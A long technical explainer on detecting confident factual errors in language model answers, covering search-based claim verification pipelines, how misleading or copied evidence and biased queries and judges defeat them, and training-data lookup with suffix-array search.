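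Labels also identify only the errors that labellers recognize. Suppose a model holds 100 false beliefs, and the labellers share 30 of them. They mark those 30 answers as correct, which trains the probe to treat similar answers as correct. The same mislabelling distorts the test. If the probe catches 35 of the other 70 errors and none of the 30, its measured recovery rate is 50%, but its true rate is 35%. Flagging any of the 30 would count as a false alarm.

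The possibility theorem has the same weakness, because its detector treats every label as correct. If the labellers mark the model's only falsehood as true, the detector will never report it, and more labels from the same people or reference database wouldn't help. Someone would have to check a sample of the answers marked correct against independent sources, such as birth records.

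## Checking claims against search results

A web search can often find evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a birth record. A page that gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu contradicts the answer "Chicago" whether the model gave it in one of ten samples or in all ten. Tong and colleagues therefore call comparison with outside evidence the most direct way to detect confident, consistent errors that come from false knowledge.

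*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) measured how much a model's verdicts change when it sees evidence. ChatGPT wrote short biographies, and freelancers checked every claim against Wikipedia. They found 58% of the claims supported and 42% unsupported or irrelevant. When ChatGPT judged such claims from memory, it accepted 90% of them, so it can have caught at most 24% of the unsupported or irrelevant ones. When it also saw retrieved Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65%, so it can have caught up to 84%. The actual shares may be lower, because some of the claims it rejected were probably true.

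### From an answer to a verdict

Most systems of this kind follow a procedure that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) calls decompose-then-verify. Suppose a model writes, "Barack Obama was born in Chicago in 1961. He later taught law there, and his lectures were wonderful."

1. A language model splits the text into claims. The first sentence contains two, one about the place and one about the year.
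2. It makes each claim self-contained, so "He later taught law there" becomes "Barack Obama taught law in Chicago".
3. It drops anything that nobody could check, such as the opinion about the lectures.
4. It writes a search query for each claim, for example "Barack Obama place of birth".
5. A search tool returns evidence, either passages from a fixed collection or the short snippets that a search engine shows under each result.
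6. A language model reads the claim with its evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided.
7. The system combines the labels into a score or a warning for the whole answer.

### Three early designs

FActScore needs only some of these steps. It checks each claim in a biography against the subject's Wikipedia article, so a claim about "his films" can keep its pronoun. The score is the share of claims that the article supports.

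Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, measured as the difference between the estimated and true average scores. A judge that wrongly accepts ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones would still get the average exactly right. ChatGPT was better at judging single claims than a small Llama model, but the Llama version often came closer to the true average because its mistakes canceled out. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, which is the worst kind of mistake for a detector.

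In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google in a system called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model and reached Google through a paid service. SAFE also added steps to rewrite vague references and remove claims irrelevant to the question.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found problems with both additions. The extra steps were slow, and in a small test the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims. More than half of the removed claims were relevant, so the check wrongly removed about 6% of all claims. VERISCORE reads each sentence together with its neighbors and extracts only claims that someone could check. Annotators preferred its list of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VERISCORE then uses each claim as the search query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

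### How losses multiply

A false claim has to survive every stage before the system can flag it. Suppose extraction keeps 95% of false claims, the search finds useful evidence for 80% of those, and the judge gives the right verdict on 85% of the ones with evidence. The share recovered is

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.646$$

or about 65%. Each rate has to come from claims that survived the stages before it. Multiplying rates from separate studies can give the wrong answer, since a claim that is hard to search for is often also hard to judge.

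The next table applies these rates to 120 false and 630 true claims, the numbers that passed the agreement check in the earlier example. It assumes that true claims pass the first two stages at the same rates and that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the true claims it checks.

| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the agreement check | 120 | 630 |
| Extracted | 114 | 599 |
| Evidence found | 91 | 479 |
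| Flagged by the judge | 78 | 24 |
| Flagged if missing evidence also counts against a claim | 100 | 144 |

The last row shows the effect of flagging every claim that lacks evidence. The recovery rate rises from 65% to 84%, but the false-alarm rate also rises, from 4% to 23%, and the share of warnings that are correct falls from three quarters to two fifths.

Song and colleagues do penalize claims for missing evidence. Their annotators read the search results for 320 claims and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% undecided. The system labels both of the last two groups "unsupported", so for nearly all the claims with that label, the search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim. The researchers examined 15 of the undecided claims further and found two too vague to check. The full text of a retrieved page confirmed another. More searching on the remaining 12 produced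 only a weak contradiction of one.

An operator should therefore see contradictions and missing evidence as separate results. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that gives no verdict when its uncertainty is still too high after retrieval. Retrieval increased the judge's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the dataset. Missing evidence can still count against a claim when a good source would surely mention the fact. For example, one biography in FActScore's data credits the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra*, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it.

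### Finding the weak stage

Claim extraction looks reliable in the one careful audit. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. They found three claims missing, one misstated and 13 that made no sense on their own. The responses were biographies and similar factual texts, which are easy to split into claims.

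Arguments and explanations are harder to check. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A system could confirm both the title and the reputation without checking whether one led to the other. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses an extractor instructed to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping them can change whether a claim is true. A person can audit claim extraction by marking the false statements in a set of answers and checking that each one appears in the claim list with its error intact.

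A search can fail even when the evidence exists. Snippets often leave out the relevant sentence. For the claim that Google maintains the Angular software framework, the evidence was in a notice at the bottom of one page but in none of the snippets. Names can also be ambiguous. A search on the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo returned a Wikipedia page about a woman of that name born in Venezuela and a Facebook profile of someone from São Paulo. Song and colleagues' three annotators each gave that claim a different label.

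Using the claim as the search query is especially risky for confident errors. A search for "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" favors the many pages that mention both Obama and Chicago. A neutral query about his place of birth avoids the problem. An auditor can record how often the retrieved text settles known false claims, then search by hand for evidence on the rest. If the auditor finds it, the original query was bad. Otherwise, the evidence may not be online.

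The judge needs its own test, with evidence that a person has chosen because it contradicts the claim. Any false claim the judge then accepts is its own mistake. Song and colleagues tested four language models on evidence from real searches. The F1 score was 0.81 to 0.84 on supported claims but only 0.64 to 0.76 on unsupported ones. (The "overall" F1 they print is identical to the supported F1 in every row, so it hides the weaker result.)

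Combining the verdicts on individual claims can give a misleading result even when the earlier stages work well. The system in *Retromorphic Testing* flags a whole answer if a single claim fails. If each true claim had an independent 4% chance of being wrongly flagged, the system would flag about 60% of answers containing 23 claims, all true. Reporting the share of supported claims can instead hide an error, because an answer with one false claim out of 23 still scores 96%. Attaching each warning to its claim is better for catching errors.

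### Agreement with people is not recall

Researchers often validate a checker by how often its verdicts match those of human raters. When most claims are true, this agreement rate depends little on how many false claims the checker catches. Suppose a checker judges 900 true claims and 100 false ones, accepting 98% of the true claims and catching 30% of the false ones. It would agree with a perfect rater on 91% of claims, while a checker that accepted every claim would agree on 90%.

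*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the more useful number, the share of unsupported claims that a checker wrongly accepts. Subtracting it from 100% gives the checker's recall on unsupported claims. The paper's comparison includes FIRE, which keeps searching until it can decide on a claim, and *VeriFastScore* (2025), a model trained to extract and judge all the claims in a response together.

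Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer, a small model (Qwen3-8B in the main version), on 1,447 worked demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.8. EAVer groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident in every claim in a group, it judges the group from memory. Otherwise it runs a search, writes a one-line summary of the evidence and uses that summary to judge the whole group.

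The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 claims with human labels. Only the search counts cover more, because they are averages over FaStFact-Bench and a second test set drawn from VeriFastScore's data:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms (estimated) | Searches per response (both sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 from memory | 39% | 4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 58% | 11% | 0 |
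| SAFE | 34% | 11% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 22% | 19 |
| FIRE | 52% | 12% | 38 |
| FActScore | 53% | 18% | 36 |
| VeriFastScore | 64% | 23% | 16 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 64% | 12% | 3 |

Zheng and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates. The estimates in this column come from their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims, assuming that 17% of the claims are unsupported. The scores of Qwen2.5-7B, which accepts almost every claim, imply that at most 17.5% are unsupported. This share may differ between checkers because each is scored only on the claims it extracted, so small differences in the column aren't meaningful.

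Search helped less than one might expect. Four prompted pipelines were run on GPT-4.1. VeriScore, FIRE and FActScore caught 11 to 14 percentage points more unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did from memory, but raised roughly three to six times as many false alarms. The fourth, SAFE, did worse on both counts. Some of the false alarms probably came from treating missing evidence as a failed check. EAVer looks much better than these older pipelines, and Qwen3-8B caught only 10% of unsupported claims before EAVer's training, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of search.

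The recall figures also leave out claims that the checker never extracted. EAVer's extraction F1 of 74% means it found between 59% and 100% of the labelled claims. If it extracts false claims as reliably as true ones, it caught between 38% and 64% of all the unsupported claims in the responses.

### Claims that the model repeats

None of the results for FActScore, VeriScore or EAVer gives recall separately for false claims that the writing model repeats across samples or states with high confidence. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested three methods that draw on external knowledge, none of them a pipeline from the table. These methods detected errors that persist under every rewording about as often as errors that some rewording corrects. (How many they also correct is a separate matter.)

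That result is what the design of a search check would lead one to expect, because the search and the judge don't use the writing model's confidence at all. Recall on repeated errors could still differ from the average for three reasons:

- Associated errors are more common on famous subjects, and the web has more about famous subjects, so the search should succeed more often. The AI search engine Perplexity lost half of its accuracy between the most common and the rarest people in Min and colleagues' test, even though it could search.
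- The judge may hold the same false belief as the writer. A judge that already takes Chicago for Obama's birthplace may read an ambiguous snippet as support.
- The web may repeat the error, and a popular misconception is the most likely case.

Only the first reason favors the checker, so the average recall is a guess at its recall on repeated errors, and is probably too high for misconceptions. The same doubt applies to the strong results in the table that came from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 can reject another model's false claims without searching, but its memory doesn't help when it has learned the same falsehood.

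A direct measurement would not be difficult. Researchers could turn each false claim in FaStFact-Bench into a question, pose it ten times to the model that wrote the claim, and report recall on the claims for which all ten answers repeat the error.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

Many systems save money by searching only when the model seems uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys the triggers they use, which include token probabilities and the popularity of the subject. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) found that uncertainty-triggered retrieval gave better answers on average than retrieving every time, with less than one search per question.

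The rule directs searches away from the errors that agreement misses. In the example of 1,000 answers, an operator who searches only for the 250 flagged answers never checks the 120 wrong ones that passed, so the recovery rate for those errors is zero however good the search is.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measured how many errors a trigger based on disagreement between samples would miss. With five samples per question, 59% of the wrong answers from a standard retrieval system showed no disagreement, so the trigger could flag at most 41% of the errors. For a system that retrieves from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, it could flag at most 58%.

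Triggering searches by popularity leaves a similar gap, because the system looks up obscure people but accepts the model's answers about famous ones, where associated errors are most common.

Uncertainty is also an imprecise guide to other errors. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), a model's stated uncertainty predicted with an AUROC of only 0.63 whether retrieval would improve its answer.

EAVer uses a trigger of this kind, but it relies on the checker's confidence instead of the writer's. This gives some protection, because a small checker may have low confidence in a claim that a larger writer always repeats. When Zheng and colleagues removed the trigger, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per response on FaStFact-Bench, but the share of unsupported claims caught stayed at 64%, so skipping the confident claims did not reduce detection on average.

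But the average could hide a problem among the claims that EAVer is sure about. Its verdicts on high-confidence claims in the second test set were 85% accurate. EAVer would get the same accuracy by accepting every claim in this group if 15% of them were false. Zheng and colleagues don't report recall within this group, where shared false beliefs would end up. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the FaStFact pipeline also skips the search for claims it can confidently settle in advance.

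As with a second model, it is better to search for the claims that pass the agreement check. If the budget doesn't cover all of them, searching for a random sample still gives an estimate of how many errors remain.

### What a claim costs

The time and computation needed to check a response depend mostly on how many times the system calls a model or a search engine for each claim. The average response in *VeriFastScore* had 14 sentences and 23 claims, and the VeriScore pipeline needs about 60 calls and 100 seconds to check it, or 2.6 calls and 4 seconds per claim. By Zheng and colleagues' count, SAFE can need 13 calls for a single claim because it writes and runs up to five search queries.

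In 2024, Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 responses with commercial models, or about 11 cents per claim at 23 claims per response. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim, so the automatic check was hardly cheaper than people. Smaller models trained for the task made automatic checking cheaper. The one Song and colleagues trained judges 10,000 claims in about two hours, not counting extraction and search. EAVer averages about three searches per response, which spreads the search cost over many claims, although that figure leaves out the computation needed to run the model.

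### Models that search before they answer

A model that searches before answering might avoid errors that a later search would expose. In Min and colleagues' test, 71% of the claims made by Perplexity, which searches the web, were supported, compared with 58% of ChatGPT's. Still, Perplexity could have got a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page. Its citations didn't help identify errors, since 36% of its supported sentences had one and so did 38% of its unsupported sentences. The test was in 2023, and current search products may be more accurate.

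More recent evidence shows that retrieval doesn't prevent confident errors. All the wrong answers in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* came from systems that had retrieved documents, and more than half of the standard system's errors were unanimous. Retrieval can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) defines a harm rate as the share of questions that a model gets right without retrieval and wrong with it.

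A model that decides when to search may not search when it needs to. *Search Wisely* (2025) measured this in an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model. The agent's rate of failing to search when it needed to was 42%, and training that rewarded confident queries lowered the rate to 35%. A newer agent, described in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), still makes fewer searches than an earlier agent when its uncertainty is low. This saves effort on easy questions but leaves confident errors unchecked.

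The same weakness matters when an operator uses a search-enabled assistant to check claims. If the assistant mistakes a false claim for common knowledge, it may approve the claim without looking anything up. The operator should require a search for every claim and ask for the passage the assistant based its verdict on, so that a person can see whether the evidence is there.

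## When the retrieved evidence repeats the error

A search corrects a false claim only if it returns evidence against the claim and the judge acts on it. Suppose a model has answered "Chicago" ten times out of ten, and an operator sends the answer to a search check. The check could approve it in four ways:

| Route | What happens to the Chicago claim | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading page from training | The search returns an old profile that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace. The model learned the error from the same page. | False evidence |
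| Model-written pages | Several websites carry biographies by a model that makes the same error, and the search returns those. | False evidence |
| Query that contains the answer | A search for "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" returns pages about his career there. | True evidence not found |
| Judge with the same belief | The search returns a page that names Honolulu, but the judge dismisses it as a mistake. | True evidence misread |

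These failures need different remedies. A better judge may not help if every retrieved page names Chicago, and more searching won't help if the judge already had the right page and rejected it.

### How easily a false page persuades a model

If a web page misled the model in training, a search may well return the same page. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured what models do when a document contradicts them. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with and without a document, and altered the answer in some of the documents. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time. It switched 90% of the time when the document was right and its own answer was wrong.

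Models were most likely to repeat errors that were plausible. When asked where a man was born, GPT-4o repeated "Sevastopol" from an altered document but not "Simpsonsopolis". Chicago is similarly plausible.

The models followed documents less often when their own answer had a high probability. Wu and colleagues therefore tested a remedy that keeps the model's own answer when its probability ranks higher than the document-based answer's. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document about four times as often, which makes the remedy a bad choice for confident errors.

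Several false passages mislead a model more often than one does. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered the evidence that a small Llama model read about claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The alterations fooled the model in 36% of cases with one false passage, 54% with two and 72% with three. Larger models are vulnerable too. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5, fabricated evidence refined to be convincing, and the models lost between 44% and 83% of their original accuracy. Pages with ordinary mistakes should do less harm than this refined evidence.

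### Why five copies count as one witness

Let $C$ be the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, $\bar C$ its negation, and $D_i$ the event that page $i$ makes the claim. After five such pages, the odds are

$$\frac{P(C \mid D_1,\dots,D_5)}{P(\bar C \mid D_1,\dots,D_5)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)} \cdot \frac{P(D_1 \mid C)}{P(D_1 \mid \bar C)} \cdot \prod_{i=2}^{5} \frac{P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},\,C)}{P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},\,\bar C)}$$

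Suppose the checker starts by giving the claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and a page whose author did some research is four times as likely to name Chicago if Chicago is right than if it is wrong. One such page brings the odds to 1 to 1. If the other four authors also did their own research, each of their pages multiplies the odds by four again. If they copied the first page without checking, they would name Chicago whether or not it was right, so their pages leave the odds at 1 to 1.

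The last two rows of the table add a birth record that names Honolulu. Such a record is assumed to be 50 times as likely to exist if Obama was born there as if he was born in Chicago.

| Evidence | Odds for Chicago | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 1 | 50% |
| Five independent pages | 256 | 99.6% |
| Five copies, treated as one page | 1 | 50% |
| Five copies, wrongly treated as independent, and the birth record | 5.1 | 84% |
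| Five copies, treated as one page, and the birth record | 0.02 | 2% |

Giving extra weight to a primary source such as a birth record is therefore not enough. The checker also has to recognize the copies.

Copies sometimes do carry evidence. If editors reject one in ten false stories and no true ones, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, and four copies raise the probability from 50% to 60%. Counting the source only once discards that evidence and leaves the probability 10 points too low, while treating the copies as independent makes it almost 40 points too high. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on sets of three reports that carried the same source label but erred independently. In all 744 cases, each model's result was within 0.001 of the result from the first report alone.

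### Do judges count copies?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four judges 80 false claims about invented people, along with news reports that stated them. Because the people don't exist, the judges had almost nothing but the reports to go on. The table gives the share of false claims that each judge accepted:

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports with a note that they share one source |
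|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation even with the note. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every true claim about invented people as well as the false ones, so its zero does not show that it could tell them apart. Without a note, it had accepted most false claims from a single report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story.

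Attributing the reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News didn't make any of the judges more likely to accept the claims either. An operator who wants primary or reputable sources to count for more probably has to build that into the scoring. This experiment doesn't test whether doing so improves verdicts.

### Tracing pages to a common origin

Removing the copies before passing the evidence to the judge is safer. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 news articles by their overlapping five-word sequences and found that 19% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of the matched pairs, about four in five shared an origin, mostly as agency stories, syndicated pieces, or articles from papers with the same owner. The rest matched only because of standard text such as login notices.

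This test linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. If misses are independent, the chance that the test misses at least one of four reprints of a page, and so treats it as a new source, is $1 - 0.92^4$, or 28%. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the test linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

To catch rewrites, Metales and colleagues look for new information instead of new wording:

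$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

$E(o)$ and $E(r)$ are the names, dates, numbers and quotations in an earlier report $o$ and a later report $r$. If eight of the ten items in the later report also appear in the earlier one, $N$ is 0.2. The test treats the later report as a copy if $N$ is below 0.4. It detected 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly merged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognized only 17% of articles by journalists who had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

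The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the judge one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites, but only to 34% for rewrites with invented details added. Phi4's acceptance of true claims fell much less, by 2.4 percentage points, while Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points.

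Comparing texts cannot link two websites that repeat the same falsehood without copying each other. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) instead checks the recorded authors, upstream sources and model families behind two sources before counting them as corroborating each other. In the most realistic of its three tests, the system found corroboration in all 104 cases. The check can't be called reliable until it has rejected some sources that share an origin.

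### Pages written by models

A model's errors can return to it through the web. If two websites publish biographies written by the same model, the pages may share no text or source and still both name Chicago. A copy test would treat them as independent. If that model also wrote the answer under review, the search check compares the model's output with more of its own output. A record of which model family wrote each page would reveal this, but few web pages include one.

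Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated a web that fills up with AI-written pages. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages through Google and gradually added 20 pages by GPT-5-nano. The added pages eventually made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed between 67% and 71%. GPT-5-nano had compiled its pages from several of the originals, and 67% of its pages were correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An operator who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice that most of the evidence now came from one model.

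In a second simulation, the added pages contained deliberately altered names and numbers. BM25, a standard keyword ranker, gave them 19% of the top ten places, while GPT-5-nano as the ranker gave them less than 0.1%. The answers hardly ever cited them. But if GPT-5-nano excluded these pages because it detected the errors, it wouldn't exclude pages that repeat a falsehood it has also learned. Neither simulation selected for errors the model had learned.

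Some search software also ranks model-written text higher because of its style. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues (2024) with discovering that neural retrievers, which match questions to pages by their embeddings, tend to rank model-written text higher. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with model-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels tended to favor the model-written versions on every dataset, though the difference was not always statistically reliable. The other eight had mixed preferences. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also trace the preference to training.

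Huang and colleagues explain that passages labeled relevant in the training data tend to be more fluent than the rest, so a retriever can learn to reward fluency. Model-written text also tends to be more fluent, so the retriever can come to favor it. They reduced this bias by balancing the training examples, and also by removing the part of the embedding that carries it.

The preference was usually small on FEVER, the dataset closest to checking a claim by search. Model-written passages took between 50.5% and about 52% of the rank-weighted places in the top five for four of the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, and 60% for the fifth. Both versions of each passage had the same meaning, so the experiment doesn't show that a false model-written page would outrank a true human-written one.

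### Queries that contain the proposed answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much a wrong answer in the request distorts a search. They built 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and had models search them to answer a question. In one condition, the user added a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure" and asked the model to check. The suggested name was wrong, and each collection held equal amounts of evidence for it and for the right answer.

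The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The table gives its effect on six other models in percentage points:

| Model | Drop in accuracy | Drop in finding contrary evidence | Drop in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
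| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Luna more often put the suggested name into its queries. Because the search tool matched keywords, it returned pages with that name. Qwen3-Next usually had the contrary evidence in its results but opened it less often. The last three mostly opened it, as before, but still got more answers wrong. A commercial search engine may be less sensitive to the exact words of a query than this tool.

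The simplest remedy is a neutral query that leaves the answer out. Fact-checking researchers adopted similar rules before search agents existed. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) rejected questions that ask for evidence that a claim is true, and *Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking* (2022) required questions that don't imply a verdict.

*AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, generated search queries with a prompt that called the claim outrageous and asked for critical questions. The researchers found this crucial for getting results that a search for the claim itself had missed. Xiao and Yu tested a similar instruction, which told models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. Qwen3-Next opened contrary evidence more often, and its accuracy rose 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points, although it opened hardly any more contrary evidence. MiniMax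 M2.5 opened contrary evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points.

Contrary queries can also raise false alarms. If a model correctly answers that Obama was born in Honolulu, a query for evidence against that answer would return pages promoting the false story that he was born in Kenya. A neutral query is the better default. A contrary query can supplement it, with the judge considering both sets of results together.

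The order of search results also matters. Xiao and Yu found that listing a page supporting the wrong answer before one supporting the right answer raised the rate at which nine models adopted the wrong answer by 8 to 66 points. When they skipped the search and gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect in only one of ten models. The two conditions differ in several ways, but giving the judge complete passages is an easy precaution.

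### When the judge has the right evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims from search to verdict. They first used small collections in which almost any search would succeed. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, although the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33 and gave definite verdicts on the other 18, but automatic consistency rules then overturned those verdicts.

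For the claim that Labor Day can't honor what workers have contributed to the country, the judge had the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". Because there was no supporting passage, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information". More searching would not have corrected this, since the judge already had the right passage. Realistic search also adds many errors of its own: accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to full collections, with some 20 million Wikipedia passages.

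In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a judge's own beliefs on its grading. They asked 13 judges whether an answer matched a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one that contradicted the judge's own answer. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements and by 22 points with plausible ones. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. The drop nearly vanished when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer, which is good evidence that belief caused it. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

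A judge that has learned "Chicago" is in a similar position when it reads a page that names Honolulu. GPT-4o's losses here seem to conflict with *ClashEval*, where it accepted 90% of the correct documents that contradicted its own answers. But the tasks differ, and many of its wrong answers in *ClashEval* were probably low-confidence guesses, which a model abandons more readily than confident errors. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may get worse in newer models, but the biased judgments it describes come from GPT-4o.

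Recent judge models also override evidence they have listed themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence on each side before ruling on claims with conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, 18 of them after listing evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts.

A judge from another model family may have learned the same error. The operator can check this with one extra call, asking the judge where Obama was born before showing it any evidence. If it answers "Chicago", the operator should use another judge for the claim. Switching families does not eliminate ordinary misreading, since Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten judges from eight families and again saw abstentions and overturned verdicts.

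The operator can also test whether a judge uses the evidence at all. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes the supporting evidence, asks for the verdict again, and finds that verdicts often stay the same. For the Chicago claim, the operator would run the judge with and without the page that names Honolulu. If the judge returns "supported" both times, the page did not change the verdict, and a person should read the page.

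## Looking the answer up in the training data

A model's training text is a fixed collection, so if the developer publishes it, software can count every passage that mentions both Obama and Chicago. A web search returns only the pages that the engine ranks highest.

A lookup can test three things, each stricter than the last:

1. Does the subject appear in the text, and how often?
2. Do the subject and the proposed answer appear near each other?
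3. Does any passage state the claim?

Software can settle the first two by counting. The third needs a person or a language model to read the passages, because writers can state a birthplace in many ways.

### Fast exact search

Scanning trillions of tokens for every question would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The string "aabaca", for example, has six endings, which sort as follows: a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The four that begin with "a" are next to each other, so counting them only requires finding the first and the last. To count a phrase in a corpus, two binary searches find where its block begins and ends, each halving the remaining list at every step. With 1.4 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps, and doubling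 the text adds only one.

Infini-gram counts a phrase in RedPajama, a corpus of that size, in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. It can also return the documents that contain a phrase or a combination of phrases, such as "Obama" AND ("Chicago" OR "Honolulu"). The RedPajama index takes up 10 TB and stays on disk during searches, which need no GPU. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index built on the raw text instead of tokens.

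*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace whole answers. It covers OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps about one for every 20 tokens, giving priority to long stretches with rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average-length answer.

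Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat matched documents as supporting evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which one match ends with "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and the next begins with "Charlemagne, Quebec". Neither match states where the singer Celine Dion was born. The Chicago error could be even more misleading. "Barack Obama was born in" and "was born in Chicago" probably both appear in any large corpus, and OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so it could highlight the whole false sentence even if no document contains it. A match for the full sentence could also come from a page that quotes the claim to deny it.

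### A famous subject and an obscure one

Suppose two models are asked where people were born. One answers "Chicago" for Obama in all ten samples, and the other answers "Portland" for Brenda Johnston in all ten, though she was born elsewhere. The counts below are invented.

| Passages in the corpus (invented) | Obama, Chicago | Obama, Honolulu | Johnston, Portland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the person | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 40 |
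| Mention the person and the city | 90,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Give the city as the birthplace | 30 | 5,000 | 0 |

The first test flags Johnston as a rare subject, but not Obama. It helps little with errors like Chicago, because a subject's popularity was no better than chance at detecting associated errors.

The second test also passes Chicago, and a higher threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that flags Chicago also flags Honolulu. This may happen often if some errors come from associations that were more frequent in training than the correct ones, as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) and Tong and colleagues argue. A co-occurrence count would then tend to favor the wrong answer.

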